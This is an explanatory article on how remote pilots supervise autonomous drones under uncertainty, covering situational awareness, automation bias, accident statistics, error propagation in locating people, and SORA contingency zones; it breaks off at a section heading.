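# How remote pilots judge whether an autonomous drone is behaving safely when several things are uncertain at once

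## What a remote pilot of an autonomous drone has to judge

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose software chooses its path and flies it. In most operations, a remote pilot on the ground remains responsible for the flight and watches it on a screen, ready to step in. The pilot mostly has to judge what the drone is doing, whether that is acceptable, and whether something is starting to go wrong.

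Suppose a multirotor drone is searching for a missing hiker, flying back and forth across a valley 40 metres above the slope with its camera angled down. Nobody is steering it. The software looks up the height of the ground ahead in a stored elevation map, called the terrain model, and the drone climbs or descends to match. The pilot watches a laptop that shows the drone's position along its planned route beside the video from its camera. The drone then climbs eight metres over what looks like level grass in the video, and the pilot has a few seconds to work out whether it should be climbing.

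### The drone, the ground station and the link

The drone's autopilot converts a target, such as a point and a height, into motor speeds many times a second. It relies on the position estimate, which the software continually calculates from satellite positioning and readings from motion sensors, a compass and an air-pressure sensor. A second onboard computer often handles the mission. It reads the terrain model, detects people in the video and selects the next point to fly to. The drone is always in one flight mode, which sets the autopilot's current task, such as following a route, holding position, returning home, landing or responding to the pilot's sticks. The drone sends telemetry (its position, speed, battery level, sensor readings and flight mode) by radio to the ground station, the computer and screens in front of the pilot. The pilot's commands go back over the same link.

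Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, describe a system of this kind, built at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana (sUAS is the industry abbreviation for small drones). Their aircraft carry the widely used ArduPilot autopilot, a custom mission computer and a camera on a gimbal (a motorised mount that points and steadies it). A human supervisor watches from the ground and picks up a handheld controller only in an emergency.

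Judging whether the drone is flying safely is difficult largely because nearly everything on the pilot's screen comes from the drone itself. The map icon shows the drone's estimated position, which may differ from its true position. If the estimate is five metres off to one side, the drone flies five metres from its planned line while the icon stays on the line, because the autopilot steers by the same estimate that the map displays. The pilot might notice the error only by watching the video or looking directly at the drone.

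### Steering, approving and supervising

A pilot who steers flies the drone directly with the sticks. A pilot who approves leaves the flying to the software but must consent to each important action, such as descending for a closer look. A pilot who supervises lets the software decide and act without waiting for consent, but can overrule it. Engineers call supervision "human on the loop", and call steering and approving "human in the loop". In *The unseen hand*, an article in an Australian flight-safety magazine from about 2023, Marchbank quotes Mitchell Bannink, the University of Adelaide's chief remote pilot, who thought civilian drone work was still mostly in the loop and had moved only slightly towards supervision.

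Distance pushes pilots towards supervising an aircraft rather than steering it continuously. In the survey *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs, a human-factors researcher at San José State University and NASA, reports that a command takes about a tenth of a second to reach an aircraft near its ground antenna, and the response takes about as long to appear on the display. A satellite link can increase the round trip to a second or more. Pilots have difficulty steering continuously with such a delay and cannot steer at all when the link breaks, so virtually all remotely piloted aircraft carry some automation.

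*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review that the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, wrote for the Air Force, defines on-the-loop control as supervising a machine that works so fast, or handles so much, that nobody expects the person to stop an error before it happens. The person can only switch the automation off or change its behaviour from outside. The pilot of a search drone has more time to react. At 8 metres a second, the drone would reach a hillside 40 metres ahead in five seconds. An alert pilot can press "hold" in that time, but a pilot who first has to work out what is going on may well be too late.

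### What the pilot needs to know

A remote pilot needs what human-factors researchers call situational awareness. The usual definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen to them in the near future. A 2021 analysis by Endsley, cited by the National Academies, found 47 studies in which people's measured awareness predicted their performance. Critics dispute both the concept and how the analysis selected its studies.

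On the search flight, perception means noticing that the drone has climbed eight metres, that it is still in route-following mode, and that the satellite fix has worsened in the last minute. Pilots can miss far more obvious problems. One pilot quoted by Hobbs did not realise the throttle had stuck until the aircraft was 300 feet past the altitude where it should have levelled off. Another apparently did not know, shortly before a crash, that the aircraft was upside down.

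Comprehension means knowing why the drone climbed. The terrain model may correctly show a rise that looks flat through the downward camera. The model may also be wrong at that spot, or the altitude reading may have drifted, so that the drone is correcting an error that does not exist. These causes look the same on the screen but call for different responses. *You Have Control* (2023), a safety leaflet from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, describes a small-drone pilot who had flown only two hours in the previous 90 days. An unfamiliar message appeared on the control screen. The pilot saw it clearly but did not recognise it as a warning, and tapped an icon to clear it. Three taps within three seconds was the command to stop the motors.

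Projection covers both where the drone will be in ten seconds and what it would do if the radio link failed now. Most larger drones store a lost-link procedure, a set of actions they carry out on their own when the link drops. Hobbs warns that any command may be the last to get through, so a brief turn towards rising ground can become permanent. In one account from his interviews, a crew set a valid lost-link procedure at the start of a flight but didn't update it. By the time the next crew took over and noticed, the procedure would have flown the aircraft into terrain.

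### The three judgements

All this awareness has to end in a verdict on the flight. Russell Bernal and colleagues give a compact statement of what the verdict involves. They list eight challenges, numbered C1 to C8, in flying by a terrain model. Seven are technical, and range from ridges missing in the model to satellite error, imprecise camera angles and slow onboard computing. C8 concerns the pilot, who must know how far to trust the drone to avoid terrain and plan its path when several of those errors may be acting together. In Russell Bernal and colleagues' words, people must assess whether the system's behaviour "remains within acceptable bounds" and "detect early signs of degradation before failure occurs". They also mention the need to interpret the behaviour in the first place. So the pilot has three things to judge:

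- what the drone's behaviour means;
- whether it is within the operating limits, the stated bounds on place, height, distance, weather and equipment condition within which the flight is acceptable;
- whether performance is getting worse, even though nothing has failed yet.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A pilot can fully understand why a drone is climbing and still see that it will exceed its maximum height. A drone can also deteriorate while staying within its limits. Suppose the pilot has set a floor of 25 metres above the ground, and on successive passes over the same field the display reads 40, 37 and 33 metres. The drone is still above the floor, but something is probably wrong. The display may also make the drone look safer than it is. If the altitude reading is six metres too high and the terrain model puts the ground six metres too low, a displayed clearance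 of 33 metres is a real clearance of 21, which is below the floor.

Degradation is the easiest of these to overlook, because each symptom looks minor when it appears. The CAA describes a drone that hit a bridge after a technical failure. On the previous flight, a less experienced crew member had seen odd compass readings but not mentioned them at the handover. The second pilot would have grounded the aircraft for more checks if they had known about the readings.

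Russell Bernal and colleagues pose C8 but do not solve it. They had not yet run acceptance tests with users or evaluated flight over hilly terrain, and they left the design of displays for situational awareness to later work. They report that, in a set of field trials where one drone almost flew into trees, they lacked awareness of how uncertain the system was at a given moment and what that meant for safety. They were only one team, flying two aircraft of the same model, but they had built the system, and a rescue service's pilots will usually know their drone less well.

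### Why watching is harder than flying

A pilot in a cockpit feels turbulence, smells smoke and hears the engine change pitch. Hobbs points out that a remote pilot has almost none of this and depends on visual displays, often columns of numbers, plus a camera view so narrow that people in the trade compare it to looking through a soda straw. The National Academies' *Human-Automation Interaction Considerations for Unmanned Aerial System Integration* (2018), the record of a workshop, adds that the camera often points away from the direction of flight. On a search, for example, the operator wants to see the ground below, but the danger is the slope in front. Even people who can see the drone directly can still misjudge its altitude. Kim Cardosi of the Volpe Center, a US transport research institute, told the same workshop about a study in which people had to fly a drone to a given altitude.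 Some stayed well below it and others went far above it.

As Bannink observes in Marchbank's article, designers make up for the missing sensations with automation, and pilots then rely on it more. This leads to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who oversee an automated system are slower to notice a fault, and slower to understand it once they have noticed it, than people who do the task by hand. "Out of the loop" here describes the state of mind of a person who is officially on the loop, not a drone that flies without human oversight. The National Academies trace the problem to lower situational awareness. Pilots also get bored and attend to something else when they have nothing to do, and the work then arrives all at once. Hobbs cites a 2006 study of US Air Force Predator drone pilots that found high levels of boredom, along with low mood and chronic fatigue.

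Endsley and David Kaber tested the effect in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They split a simulated control task into monitoring displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and varied how much of this the computer did. Thirty people worked under the various divisions, and the automation failed from time to time. People recovered worse from the failures when the computer had been carrying out the chosen option. The experiment is old and involved no drones, so its numbers do not transfer to a search flight, but the direction of the result matters because a supervising pilot has given up that same part of the task.

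The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. A pilot who has watched two hundred faultless flights has had little reason to watch the next one closely. Such a drone may well crash less often overall, but its pilot is less likely to notice and correct a failure when one happens. Manual skill also fades, so the CAA advises pilots who mostly use automated modes to practise bringing the drone back by hand.

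A crash in North Dakota in August 2021 gives some idea of what a takeover can demand of a pilot. Marchbank recounts how the ground workstation of a Global Hawk, a large Air Force surveillance drone, locked up after 14 hours of flight. The aircraft's software had a programme for flying home in such a case. But the pilot did not cut the ground link, and the aircraft arrived too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground. Investigators found that it would have descended normally if the link had been cut. Inattention is not the obvious explanation, because the workstation failed first. The pilot needed to know how the aircraft would behave with and without the ground link, and to act on that knowledge while the workstation was locked up.

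Automation bias means accepting what a machine reports or proposes despite available evidence against it. Unlike an out-of-the-loop pilot, who has not looked at the video, a biased pilot sees branches in it where the map shows open field and still trusts the map. The National Academies cite experiments from the 1990s in which correct recommendations from automated decision aids improved people's decisions, while incorrect ones increased their chance of making the same error.

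This undermines the usual case for having a human supervisor, which assumes that the human is an independent check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the position estimate is dangerously wrong on one flight in 100, and a pilot judging from the video alone would miss one in ten of these errors. A dangerous error would then go unnoticed on one flight in 1,000. If the neat icon on the map leads the same pilot to miss half of the errors, that rises to one flight in 200.

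### What the accident rates show

Remotely piloted aircraft have mostly crashed more often than crewed ones, as one would expect if remote supervision is this hard. In the early 2000s, according to Hobbs, some types had accident rates 30 to 300 times that of general aviation (roughly, private and light commercial flying). Later comparisons come mainly from the US armed forces, as reported by Hobbs, Air Force Times (2022) and Air Force Times (2024). The Air Force counts an accident as Class A if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs more than $2.5 million. Class B covers lesser injuries and damage from $600,000 to $2.5 million.

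| Period | Events per 100,000 flying hours | Uncrewed | Crewed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 2013 | US Army, accidents | 49.3 | 4.4 | Hobbs |
| 2015 | US Air Force, aircraft destroyed (uncrewed: MQ-9 only) | 4.0 | 0.41 | Hobbs |
| Fiscal 2021 | US Air Force, Class A | 1.96 | 0.94 | Air Force Times |
| Fiscal 2023 | US Air Force, Class A | 2.91 | 1.18 | Air Force Times |
| Fiscal 2023 | US Air Force, Class B | 0.23 | 1.95 | Air Force Times |

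The gap in accident rates between drones and crewed aircraft depends heavily on what is counted and which aircraft are compared. The Army admitted that its units under-reported drone accidents, so its figure for drones may be too low. Hobbs prefers to count destroyed aircraft, which leaves less room for differences in definition, and by that measure the gap in 2015 was about tenfold. At the 2018 National Academies workshop, Endsley presented Air Force data showing a sixfold gap in mishaps. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in fiscal 2011 the Air Force's drones had 3.8 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours, a lower rate than its F-16 fighters had.

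In fiscal 2023, the combined rate of Class A and Class B accidents was almost the same for drones (3.14) and crewed aircraft (3.13), but the drone accidents were far more likely to be Class A, the most severe class. Pilots on board may be better at saving a damaged aircraft. Drones may also have fewer backup systems, or crews may accept the loss of an aircraft with nobody in it. These rates are not enough to distinguish between the explanations, and a single year is limited evidence.

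They also do not isolate the pilot's judgement. Hobbs blames uncertified components and a lack of backup systems, as well as designs that suit the human operator poorly. The Air Force lost six MQ-9s, which are large propeller-driven drones, in fiscal 2023, after problems ranging from engine and electrical failures to loss of control. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) describes another MQ-9 that went into the sea in December 2024 because its propeller had come uncoupled from the engine, a failure that the pilot could not have reversed by being more aware of it.

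Since then the general trend has improved. The Air Force had fewer Class A accidents in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade, and its rate for the first months of 2026 was the lowest of the 2020s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents*. These figures combine crewed and uncrewed aircraft, so they don't show whether the gap between the two has narrowed.

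Large military aircraft are in any case a poor guide to small search drones, and the CAA's figures are more relevant. Human error caused over 30% of the loss-of-control events that British operators reported in 2021, more than any other factor. That category includes slips such as pressing the wrong button or fitting a propeller badly, so it overstates how many of these events came from misjudging a drone in flight. It may also leave out some misjudgments, because the drone that hit the bridge had a technical failure, even though a pilot who had heard about the compass would not have launched it.

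## How small errors add up to a large one

To judge whether a drone is behaving safely, a pilot needs some idea of how wrong its data may be. Suppose the search drone's camera picks out a hiker lying on the hillside, and a marker appears on the map. The marker's position is calculated from half a dozen inputs, each slightly wrong. Depending on how those errors combine, the hiker may be 5 metres from the marker or 30. The drone also uses most of these inputs to keep clear of the ground.

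### How each error reaches the result

Russell Bernal and colleagues set out the calculation, in which errors can enter at every step. A vision model draws a box around the person in a video frame. The software looks up where the drone was at that moment and which way the camera was pointing. It then projects a line from the camera through the centre of the box and reports the point where the line meets the terrain model.

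Satellite positioning sets the start of the line. An error in that position moves the marker by the same distance in the same direction and also takes the drone off its planned path. These errors arise because the atmosphere disturbs satellite signals and valley walls reflect them. Russell Bernal and colleagues treat errors of 1 to 3 metres as modest.

If the software underestimates the drone's altitude, the line starts too low and meets the ground too soon, so the marker falls short of the person. If it overestimates the altitude, the marker lands beyond them.

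The camera angle comes from sensors in the gimbal, which can drift, wear out or lag behind the camera's movement. Many of them measure the angle only relative to the drone's body, so any error in the drone's estimate of its own tilt adds to the sensor's error. The gimbals on the Notre Dame aircraft turn on only two axes, so the whole drone has to rotate to aim the camera left or right. A compass error therefore swings the line sideways.

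The terrain model holds one elevation for every 1 to 10 metres of ground, depending on the region. It can miss a narrow ridge between two data points or make a gully look shallower than it is. Where the model puts the ground too high, the line meets it too soon, as it would if the drone were too low.

Object detection adds its own error because the box may sit slightly off the person. In one of the Notre Dame software tests, the simulated camera had a 74-degree view across 1,920 pixels, so a pixel near the centre covered about 0.045 degrees. From 50 metres up, a box ten pixels too high or too low would move the marker by 0.8 metres with the camera looking down at 45 degrees, and by 3.4 metres at 20 degrees. If the person is standing, even a perfectly placed box causes a small error, because its centre is at about waist height and the camera's line of sight through that point meets the ground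 a metre or more behind them.

Timing is the least visible source of error. The computer must match each video frame to the drone's position and camera angle at that instant. In a tenth of a second, a drone moving at 8 metres a second covers 0.8 metres, and one turning at 30 degrees a second swings its camera through 3 degrees. Russell Bernal and colleagues add that delays make failures hard to diagnose, because a late calculation and a faulty map can produce the same wrong marker.

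### What the Notre Dame team measured

The team flew two drones, nicknamed Fuchsia and Lime, at a farm in southern Michigan. One part of the farm was almost flat, varying in height by about a metre, and another had a gully where the height varied by at least 6 metres. They also ran tests on a 16-metre toboggan hill in an Indiana park, but did so from the ground because they didn't have permission to fly there.

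In the simplest test, each drone hovered twice at the same spot. On the ground, Fuchsia's horizontal position was uncertain by about 4 metres and Lime's by about 2.5 metres. In the air, the uncertainty fell to about 1 metre for Fuchsia and about 0.3 metres for Lime.

The altitude readings were less reliable. According to the terrain model, the flat field lies 274 to 275 metres above sea level. On the ground there, Fuchsia reported 280 metres in one test, which is 5 or 6 metres too high. In another test on the same day, it reported 270 metres before one hover, which is 4 or 5 metres too low, and 272 metres before the other.

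Next, the team gave a drone the coordinates of a point on the ground, had it aim its camera there, and used the software to calculate the location at the centre of the picture. The horizontal error averaged about 1.5 metres, with a maximum of about 4.2 metres. The elevation error stayed below 1 metre, even in the gully. Russell Bernal and colleagues call these results strong, given everything that could have gone wrong.

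But this test could hardly have detected an altitude error. The drone used the same altitude estimate to aim the camera and to work out what the camera was looking at. If the estimate is 4 metres too low, the camera points at the wrong patch of grass, but the calculation then cancels the error and returns the original coordinates. The team noticed this and drew a diagram of it. The small elevation error doesn't show that the drone measured its altitude accurately either, because the elevation in the result comes from the map.

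The mistake no longer cancelled out when the team used the software to locate a real person in the picture. In one test on the flat field, the drone's altitude estimate was too low, and the marker landed between the drone and the person. In one test at the gully, the estimate was too high, and the marker landed beyond the person.

The worst results came from a set of gully flights with high HDOP (horizontal dilution of precision, a number that rises when the satellites' arrangement makes the horizontal position less accurate). The drone kept flying too far left because its position estimate was to the right of its true position, and it once almost hit the trees. Location errors in these tests exceeded 10 metres, more than twice the maximum in the aiming test.

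Another field test exposed a timing problem. One drone detected a person and sent the coordinates to a second drone, and both were supposed to turn to face that spot. This worked repeatedly in the laboratory with the real onboard computers and a simulated aircraft. At the farm, the radio network had different delays and some messages never arrived, so the team had to change the receiving software.

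### Random error and lack of knowledge

Random error changes from one reading to the next and falls on both sides of the true value, so averaging reduces it. If 100 independent readings are each typically 2 metres out, their average is typically only 0.2 metres out. Taking more readings will not reveal a fixed error that nobody has noticed, such as a compass mounted two degrees askew or a wood missing from the map. Engineers call random error aleatory uncertainty, and this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty.

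The Michigan altitude errors could count as random or systematic, depending on the timescale. Over many flights, the reading is sometimes high and sometimes low. During one flight, though, it may stay several metres off in the same direction. If the drone reports 280 metres, a hundred readings would average about 280 even if the true altitude were several metres different, and their steadiness would make the figure look trustworthy. The pilot is responsible for the current flight, so it helps little that the errors would average out over fifty flights.

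A pilot can sometimes detect an error of this kind. If a drone reports an altitude of 280 metres while standing on ground mapped at 274.5 metres, its reading is probably 5.5 metres too high, and the software can subtract the difference before take-off. However, the correction does not stay accurate. Fuchsia's reported ground altitude differed by 2 metres between its two hovers, so a correction made before one would have been 2 metres out for the other.

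HDOP describes how much the satellites' geometry magnifies errors in the signals, but it does not detect a signal that has bounced off a cliff and pushes the position estimate steadily to one side. At the gully, the drone flew consistently left of its line rather than scattering to both sides, so the error was a bias for the length of those tests, whatever its cause.

The spread of past errors can also suggest a bias. *RescueAR* (2021) tested location-finding with a Mavic Mini 2, a small consumer drone, and drew circles on the user's display to show the uncertainty. The computed location was within 2.6 metres of the measured one 68% of the time, and within 3 metres 99% of the time. If the errors had scattered evenly around zero in every direction, the 99% radius should have been about twice the 68% radius, or roughly 5.2 metres. Radii this close together suggest that many of the errors were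 about the same size, perhaps because of a constant offset. A small set of measurements could also produce this pattern.

### The geometry of a located point

When a drone's camera points at an angle θ below the horizontal (the depression angle), its line of sight meets level ground at a horizontal distance of h/tan θ, where h is the drone's height. For a drone 50 metres above the ground, that distance is 50 metres at 45° and 137 metres at 20°.

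An altitude error e changes this distance by e/tan θ. An error in terrain height has the same effect, because only the height difference between drone and ground matters. A small angle error δ, in radians, changes the distance by about hδ/sin²θ. The sine is squared because a shallower line is longer, so the same change in angle moves its far end further, and because it meets the ground at a slant, which further increases the movement along the ground.

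Suppose the altitude is off by 4 metres, the camera angle by 2° (0.035 radians), the satellite position by 1.5 metres and the terrain model by 1 metre. The altitude error is slightly smaller than in the worst Michigan readings. The table shows the resulting shifts in the marker at three camera angles. The root-sum-square is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, and the worst-case sum is the sum of the shifts themselves.

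| Source of error | Size | Looking straight down | At 45° | At 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 4 m | 0 m | 4.0 m | 11.0 m |
| Camera angle | 2° | 1.7 m | 3.5 m | 14.9 m |
| Satellite position | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Terrain model | 1 m | 0 m | 1.0 m | 2.7 m |
| Root-sum-square | | 2.3 m | 5.6 m | 19 m |
| Worst-case sum | | 3.2 m | 10 m | 30 m |

The columns differ only in the direction of the drone's camera. A pilot who sees a figure at the far edge of a field, at 20°, should expect the marker to be about 19 metres off. The pilot can reduce this error to about 2 metres by flying over the spot and pointing the camera straight down, provided the satellite position is as accurate as assumed in the table.

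Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest one contributes most of the total. At 20°, a perfect satellite fix would reduce the root-sum-square by less than 10 centimetres, so a better satellite receiver would be almost useless for this job. Halving the camera error would reduce the root-sum-square from 19 metres to about 14.

The formula for the angle is an approximation, and it becomes less accurate as the camera points closer to the horizon. If the software uses 20° but the true angle is 18°, the person is 16.5 metres further away than the marker; if the true angle is 22°, they are 13.6 metres nearer. The table also leaves out compass error. A 2° compass error would move the marker sideways by 1.7 metres at 45° and 4.8 metres at 20°, but including it would hardly change the root-sum-square.

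Some measurements support the general pattern the formulas predict. *Leveraging Augmented Reality for Improved Situational Awareness During UAV-Driven Search and Rescue* (2024) reports an average location error of 1.5 metres with the camera pointing straight down, 1.8 at 75°, 2.2 at 60° and 3.6 at 45°. Between straight down and 45°, the error grew by a factor of 2.4, the same as the root-sum-square in the table. The agreement is partly coincidental, because that system ignored depth in its calculation, which was an extra source of error at shallow angles. Average error also rose with height, from 1.3 metres at a height of 10 metres to 2.5 at 20 and 2.9 at 30. The measurements stop at 45°, well short of the shallow angles where the formulas predict the largest errors.

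### Which way of adding is right

The root-sum-square is right when the errors are independent, meaning that the size and direction of one give no information about the others. Four such errors are seldom all in the same direction, so their combined error is usually well below the sum of their sizes. The inputs must also be the same kind of number, normally standard deviations, which measure the typical spread around the true value.

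The answer is then also a typical error, not a limit. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the marker at 45° will be more than 5.6 metres out about one time in three, and more than 11 metres out about one time in twenty. Eleven metres exceeds the "worst case" of 10 metres. The sum is a true worst case only if each input is a maximum, and 4 metres of altitude error was clearly not the maximum in Michigan.

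A pilot needs to know what a specification means by "accurate to 2 metres". *Measurement Errors in Range-Based Localization Algorithms for UAVs* (2020), which deals with drones that locate a radio device by measuring their distance from it, defines accuracy as the largest possible error. Other sources use the word for the average error, or for the radius that contains 68% of errors. A worst-case sum that includes an average error will understate the worst case, even though it looks cautious.

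Plain addition is right when errors share a cause that pushes them all in the same direction. In general, two errors of size a and b combine to √(a² + b² + 2ρab), where ρ is their correlation, a number from −1 to 1. At 45°, the altitude and camera shifts are 4.0 and 3.5 metres. They combine to 5.3 metres if they are independent (ρ = 0), 7.5 metres if they always rise and fall together (ρ = 1), and 0.5 metres if they always oppose each other (ρ = −1). The aiming test in Michigan was a case of cancellation, because one wrong altitude entered the calculation twice with opposite effects.

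Errors on a drone often share a cause. Poor satellite geometry can make both horizontal position and altitude less accurate. A clock that runs late attaches the wrong position and the wrong camera angle to a frame. If the drone's tilt estimate is wrong, every object in the picture moves the same way, so agreement between two markers is no evidence that either is right.

Several drones can also share an error. In October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), a record of one of the collisions, lists no injuries. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the first drone's last broadcast altitude was its planned one, about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane's boom reached about 300 feet. If such a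 collision happened at random on one flight in 10,000 (an invented figure), the chance of two particular flights both ending that way would be one in 100 million. But the crane was in the same place for both drones, and whatever failed to keep the first away from it evidently failed for the second too. The AOPA, a US pilots' association, drew the same conclusion and wrote of a "systemic problem".

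For most flights, it makes sense for the pilot to add the errors that will probably hold steady for the whole flight, combine the random ones by root-sum-square, and add the two results. If the altitude and terrain errors in the table are steady and the other two are random, the marker could be 8.8 metres out at 45° and about 29 metres out at 20°. When the direction of a steady error is known, it is best to correct it.

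### Clearance over trees

The same errors also reduce the drone's height above whatever is below it. Suppose the pilot plans to fly 30 metres above the ground, over a wood that the terrain model leaves out. Elevation maps often show bare earth, and the Notre Dame model takes its heights from one such map. It can use satellite images to label an area as woodland, but the label does not give the height of the trees.

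If a drone is planned to fly 30 metres above the ground and the trees are 20 metres tall, it should clear them by 10 metres. If its altitude reading is 5 metres too high, the drone flies 5 metres lower than planned, and the clearance drops to 5 metres. If the ground is also 1 metre higher than the map shows, the clearance is only 4 metres, while the display still shows an altitude of 30 metres.

The method of adding the errors hardly matters here. Combining the altitude and terrain errors by root-sum-square gives 5.1 metres instead of 6, so the clearance would be 4.9 metres instead of 4. Most of the loss comes from the trees, which take 20 metres off the clearance on every pass. They are not a measurement error, and no formula includes them until somebody finds out they are there. The pilot has to decide before take-off how large a margin to keep against all this.

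Position error can use up the remaining clearance. If a drone strays 4 metres towards the hill on a 30-degree slope, the ground beneath it is 2.3 metres higher. If it strays 10 metres, the ground is 5.8 metres higher, which is more than the clearance that was left.

Small errors also added up in the crash of an uncrewed cargo aeroplane during a test flight in West Virginia on 17 March 2026. NTSB Reports' *March 17, 2026 · Pyka Pelican Cargo · N136ZP* (2026), a copy of findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), records that before the flight the operator's staff measured the tops of nearby trees as 46 feet (14 metres) above the runway. The trees stood on lower ground than the runway, but the planning software read the figure as height above the ground at their base, so it placed the treetops too low by the difference in ground level. The staff also missed one tree that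 was about 15 feet taller than its neighbours.

The two mistakes added up for that tree. The crew had flown several passes to check the approach and the clearance, and posted an observer level with the tallest obstacle they knew of. The pilot then let the aircraft land itself. A wing touched a tree about 60 feet above the ground, and the aircraft hit a power line and broke up. The missed 15 feet (4.6 metres) would have used up the 4 metres left in the example.

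### The Pendleton crashes

The West Virginia aircraft had no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and the NTSB noted that one could have detected the tree in time to abort the landing. But lidar can also cause errors. On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones shut off their own motors in mid-air at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon.

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting on NTSB documents, describes two crashes soon after Amazon updated the drones' software. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), false lidar readings led the software to register a touchdown, and it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, the same thing happened to the second drone at 183 feet (56 metres).

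In its one-sentence finding on the cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the NTSB says that an "improper altitude indication" from a recent software update led to a loss of engine power in flight, and does not mention rain.

Sources disagree about the role of rain. Claims Journal reports that the drones were flying through light rain, and cites the NTSB as saying that the update had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse. DroneDJ (2025) gives a similar account, in which the update made the sensors more sensitive. But FLYING reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's record lists visual flying conditions, but light rain can fall in good visibility. A final report should carry more weight than earlier investigation documents, so the software update and the false altitude are well established as causes,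 but the rain is doubtful.

Neither a root-sum-square nor a worst-case sum would have predicted these crashes, because both methods assume that a somewhat larger error does somewhat more harm. The landing software had to make a yes-or-no decision, and once the false reading changed that decision, the drone dropped. A fall from 66 metres takes about four seconds, so a supervising pilot had almost no chance to help. The only useful warning about the second drone was the crash of the first, and it was useful only to somebody who suspected that both had the same fault.

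The previous model, the MK27, had a partial defence against a shared fault: two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which the ground pushed in on landing. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the software confirmed a landing only if at least two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Suppose each sensor falsely signals a landing once in 1,000 descents, again an invented rate. If the sensors fail independently, at least two will do so together in about three of every million descents. This estimate would not apply to three lidars running the same faulty update, since they could all fail together, but a lidar fault should not make a metal prong fail.

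Amazon did not include the switches on the MK30. The company called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. It also said it had found other ways to replicate what the switches did, and now used several sensor inputs so that a stray lidar reading could not cause a crash. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, approved changes to the altitude sensing on 12 March 2025. By then Amazon had identified dust around its site near Phoenix as another possible source of false altitude readings.

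## Setting the limits of acceptable behaviour before take-off

A pilot who knows that the displayed altitude may be several metres out should work out how to allow for it before the flight. A usable limit specifies something the pilot can see, a value at which to act, and a first action. For example, a pilot told to climb when the displayed clearance falls to 16 metres only has to read a number to know when to act, whereas an instruction to "keep well clear of the trees" has to be interpreted when there is least time to think.

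### Three zones around a flight

To set limits on where a drone may fly, many operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for showing a regulator that a flight is safe enough for people who have no part in it. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, set out version 2.5 in its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted that version in September 2025 in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), and still described it as the latest in a June 2026 revision of its rules. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, announced that it would accept only version 2.5 for new applications from 31 March 2026.

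SORA defines three zones for a flight. The drone stays in the flight area (formally the "flight geography") as long as everything is normal. The contingency area surrounds it. A drone that enters this area counts as being in an abnormal situation, whatever the reason, and the pilot must start a contingency procedure, such as stopping the drone and flying it back. If the drone reaches the outer edge, the flight counts as out of control, and the pilot switches to an emergency procedure, such as cutting the motors. The drone should then come down within the third zone, a strip of land called the ground buffer.

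A flight can leave the normal state without crossing a boundary. JARUS also counts a flight as out of control if the drone leaves its route and the pilot cannot command it, even in the middle of the flight area. It classifies any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence" the same way.

SORA covers the risk of death to uninvolved people on the ground and in crewed aircraft, and EASA leaves collisions between two drones to a future revision. A search drone could stay inside its approved zones and still fly into a tree on an empty hillside. The operator therefore has to set limits on clearance, battery and position quality that also protect the drone and the search.

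### How wide the contingency area must be

In slides on the method, EASA bases the contingency area on the pilot's reaction time and the time needed for the manoeuvre. For a drone that flies straight at the boundary, the width needed is

d = vt + v²/2a + e

where v is the speed over the ground, t the time before the drone starts to brake, a the braking rate and e the position error.

If noticing, deciding and signal delay take a total of 6 seconds, a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 90 metres before it begins to slow down. Braking at 3 m/s² takes another 37.5 metres. With 5 metres of position error, the contingency area has to be 132.5 metres wide, and the pilot has to react as soon as the icon leaves the flight area. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation office, adds up the same kinds of distance. It calculates braking distance from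 the drone's tilt, and by its formula 3 m/s² corresponds to a tilt of about 17 degrees.

More than two-thirds of the 132.5 metres is the distance flown during the 6-second reaction time. Slowing down reduces this reaction distance in proportion to speed and the braking distance in proportion to speed squared. At the search drone's 8 m/s, the total is 64 metres. A tailwind can cancel this benefit by increasing the drone's speed over the ground. If 15 m/s is the drone's speed through the air and it has an 8 m/s tailwind, it crosses the ground at 23 m/s and needs 231 metres, even if it brakes at the same rate.

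A common starting point for the ground buffer is the 1:1 rule, which makes the buffer as wide as the drone is high. A drone flying at 15 m/s at a height of 40 metres would travel about 43 metres horizontally after its motors stopped, ignoring air resistance. Air resistance shortens that distance and a tailwind lengthens it, so a 40-metre buffer is roughly right here but leaves little margin.

### Guard bands

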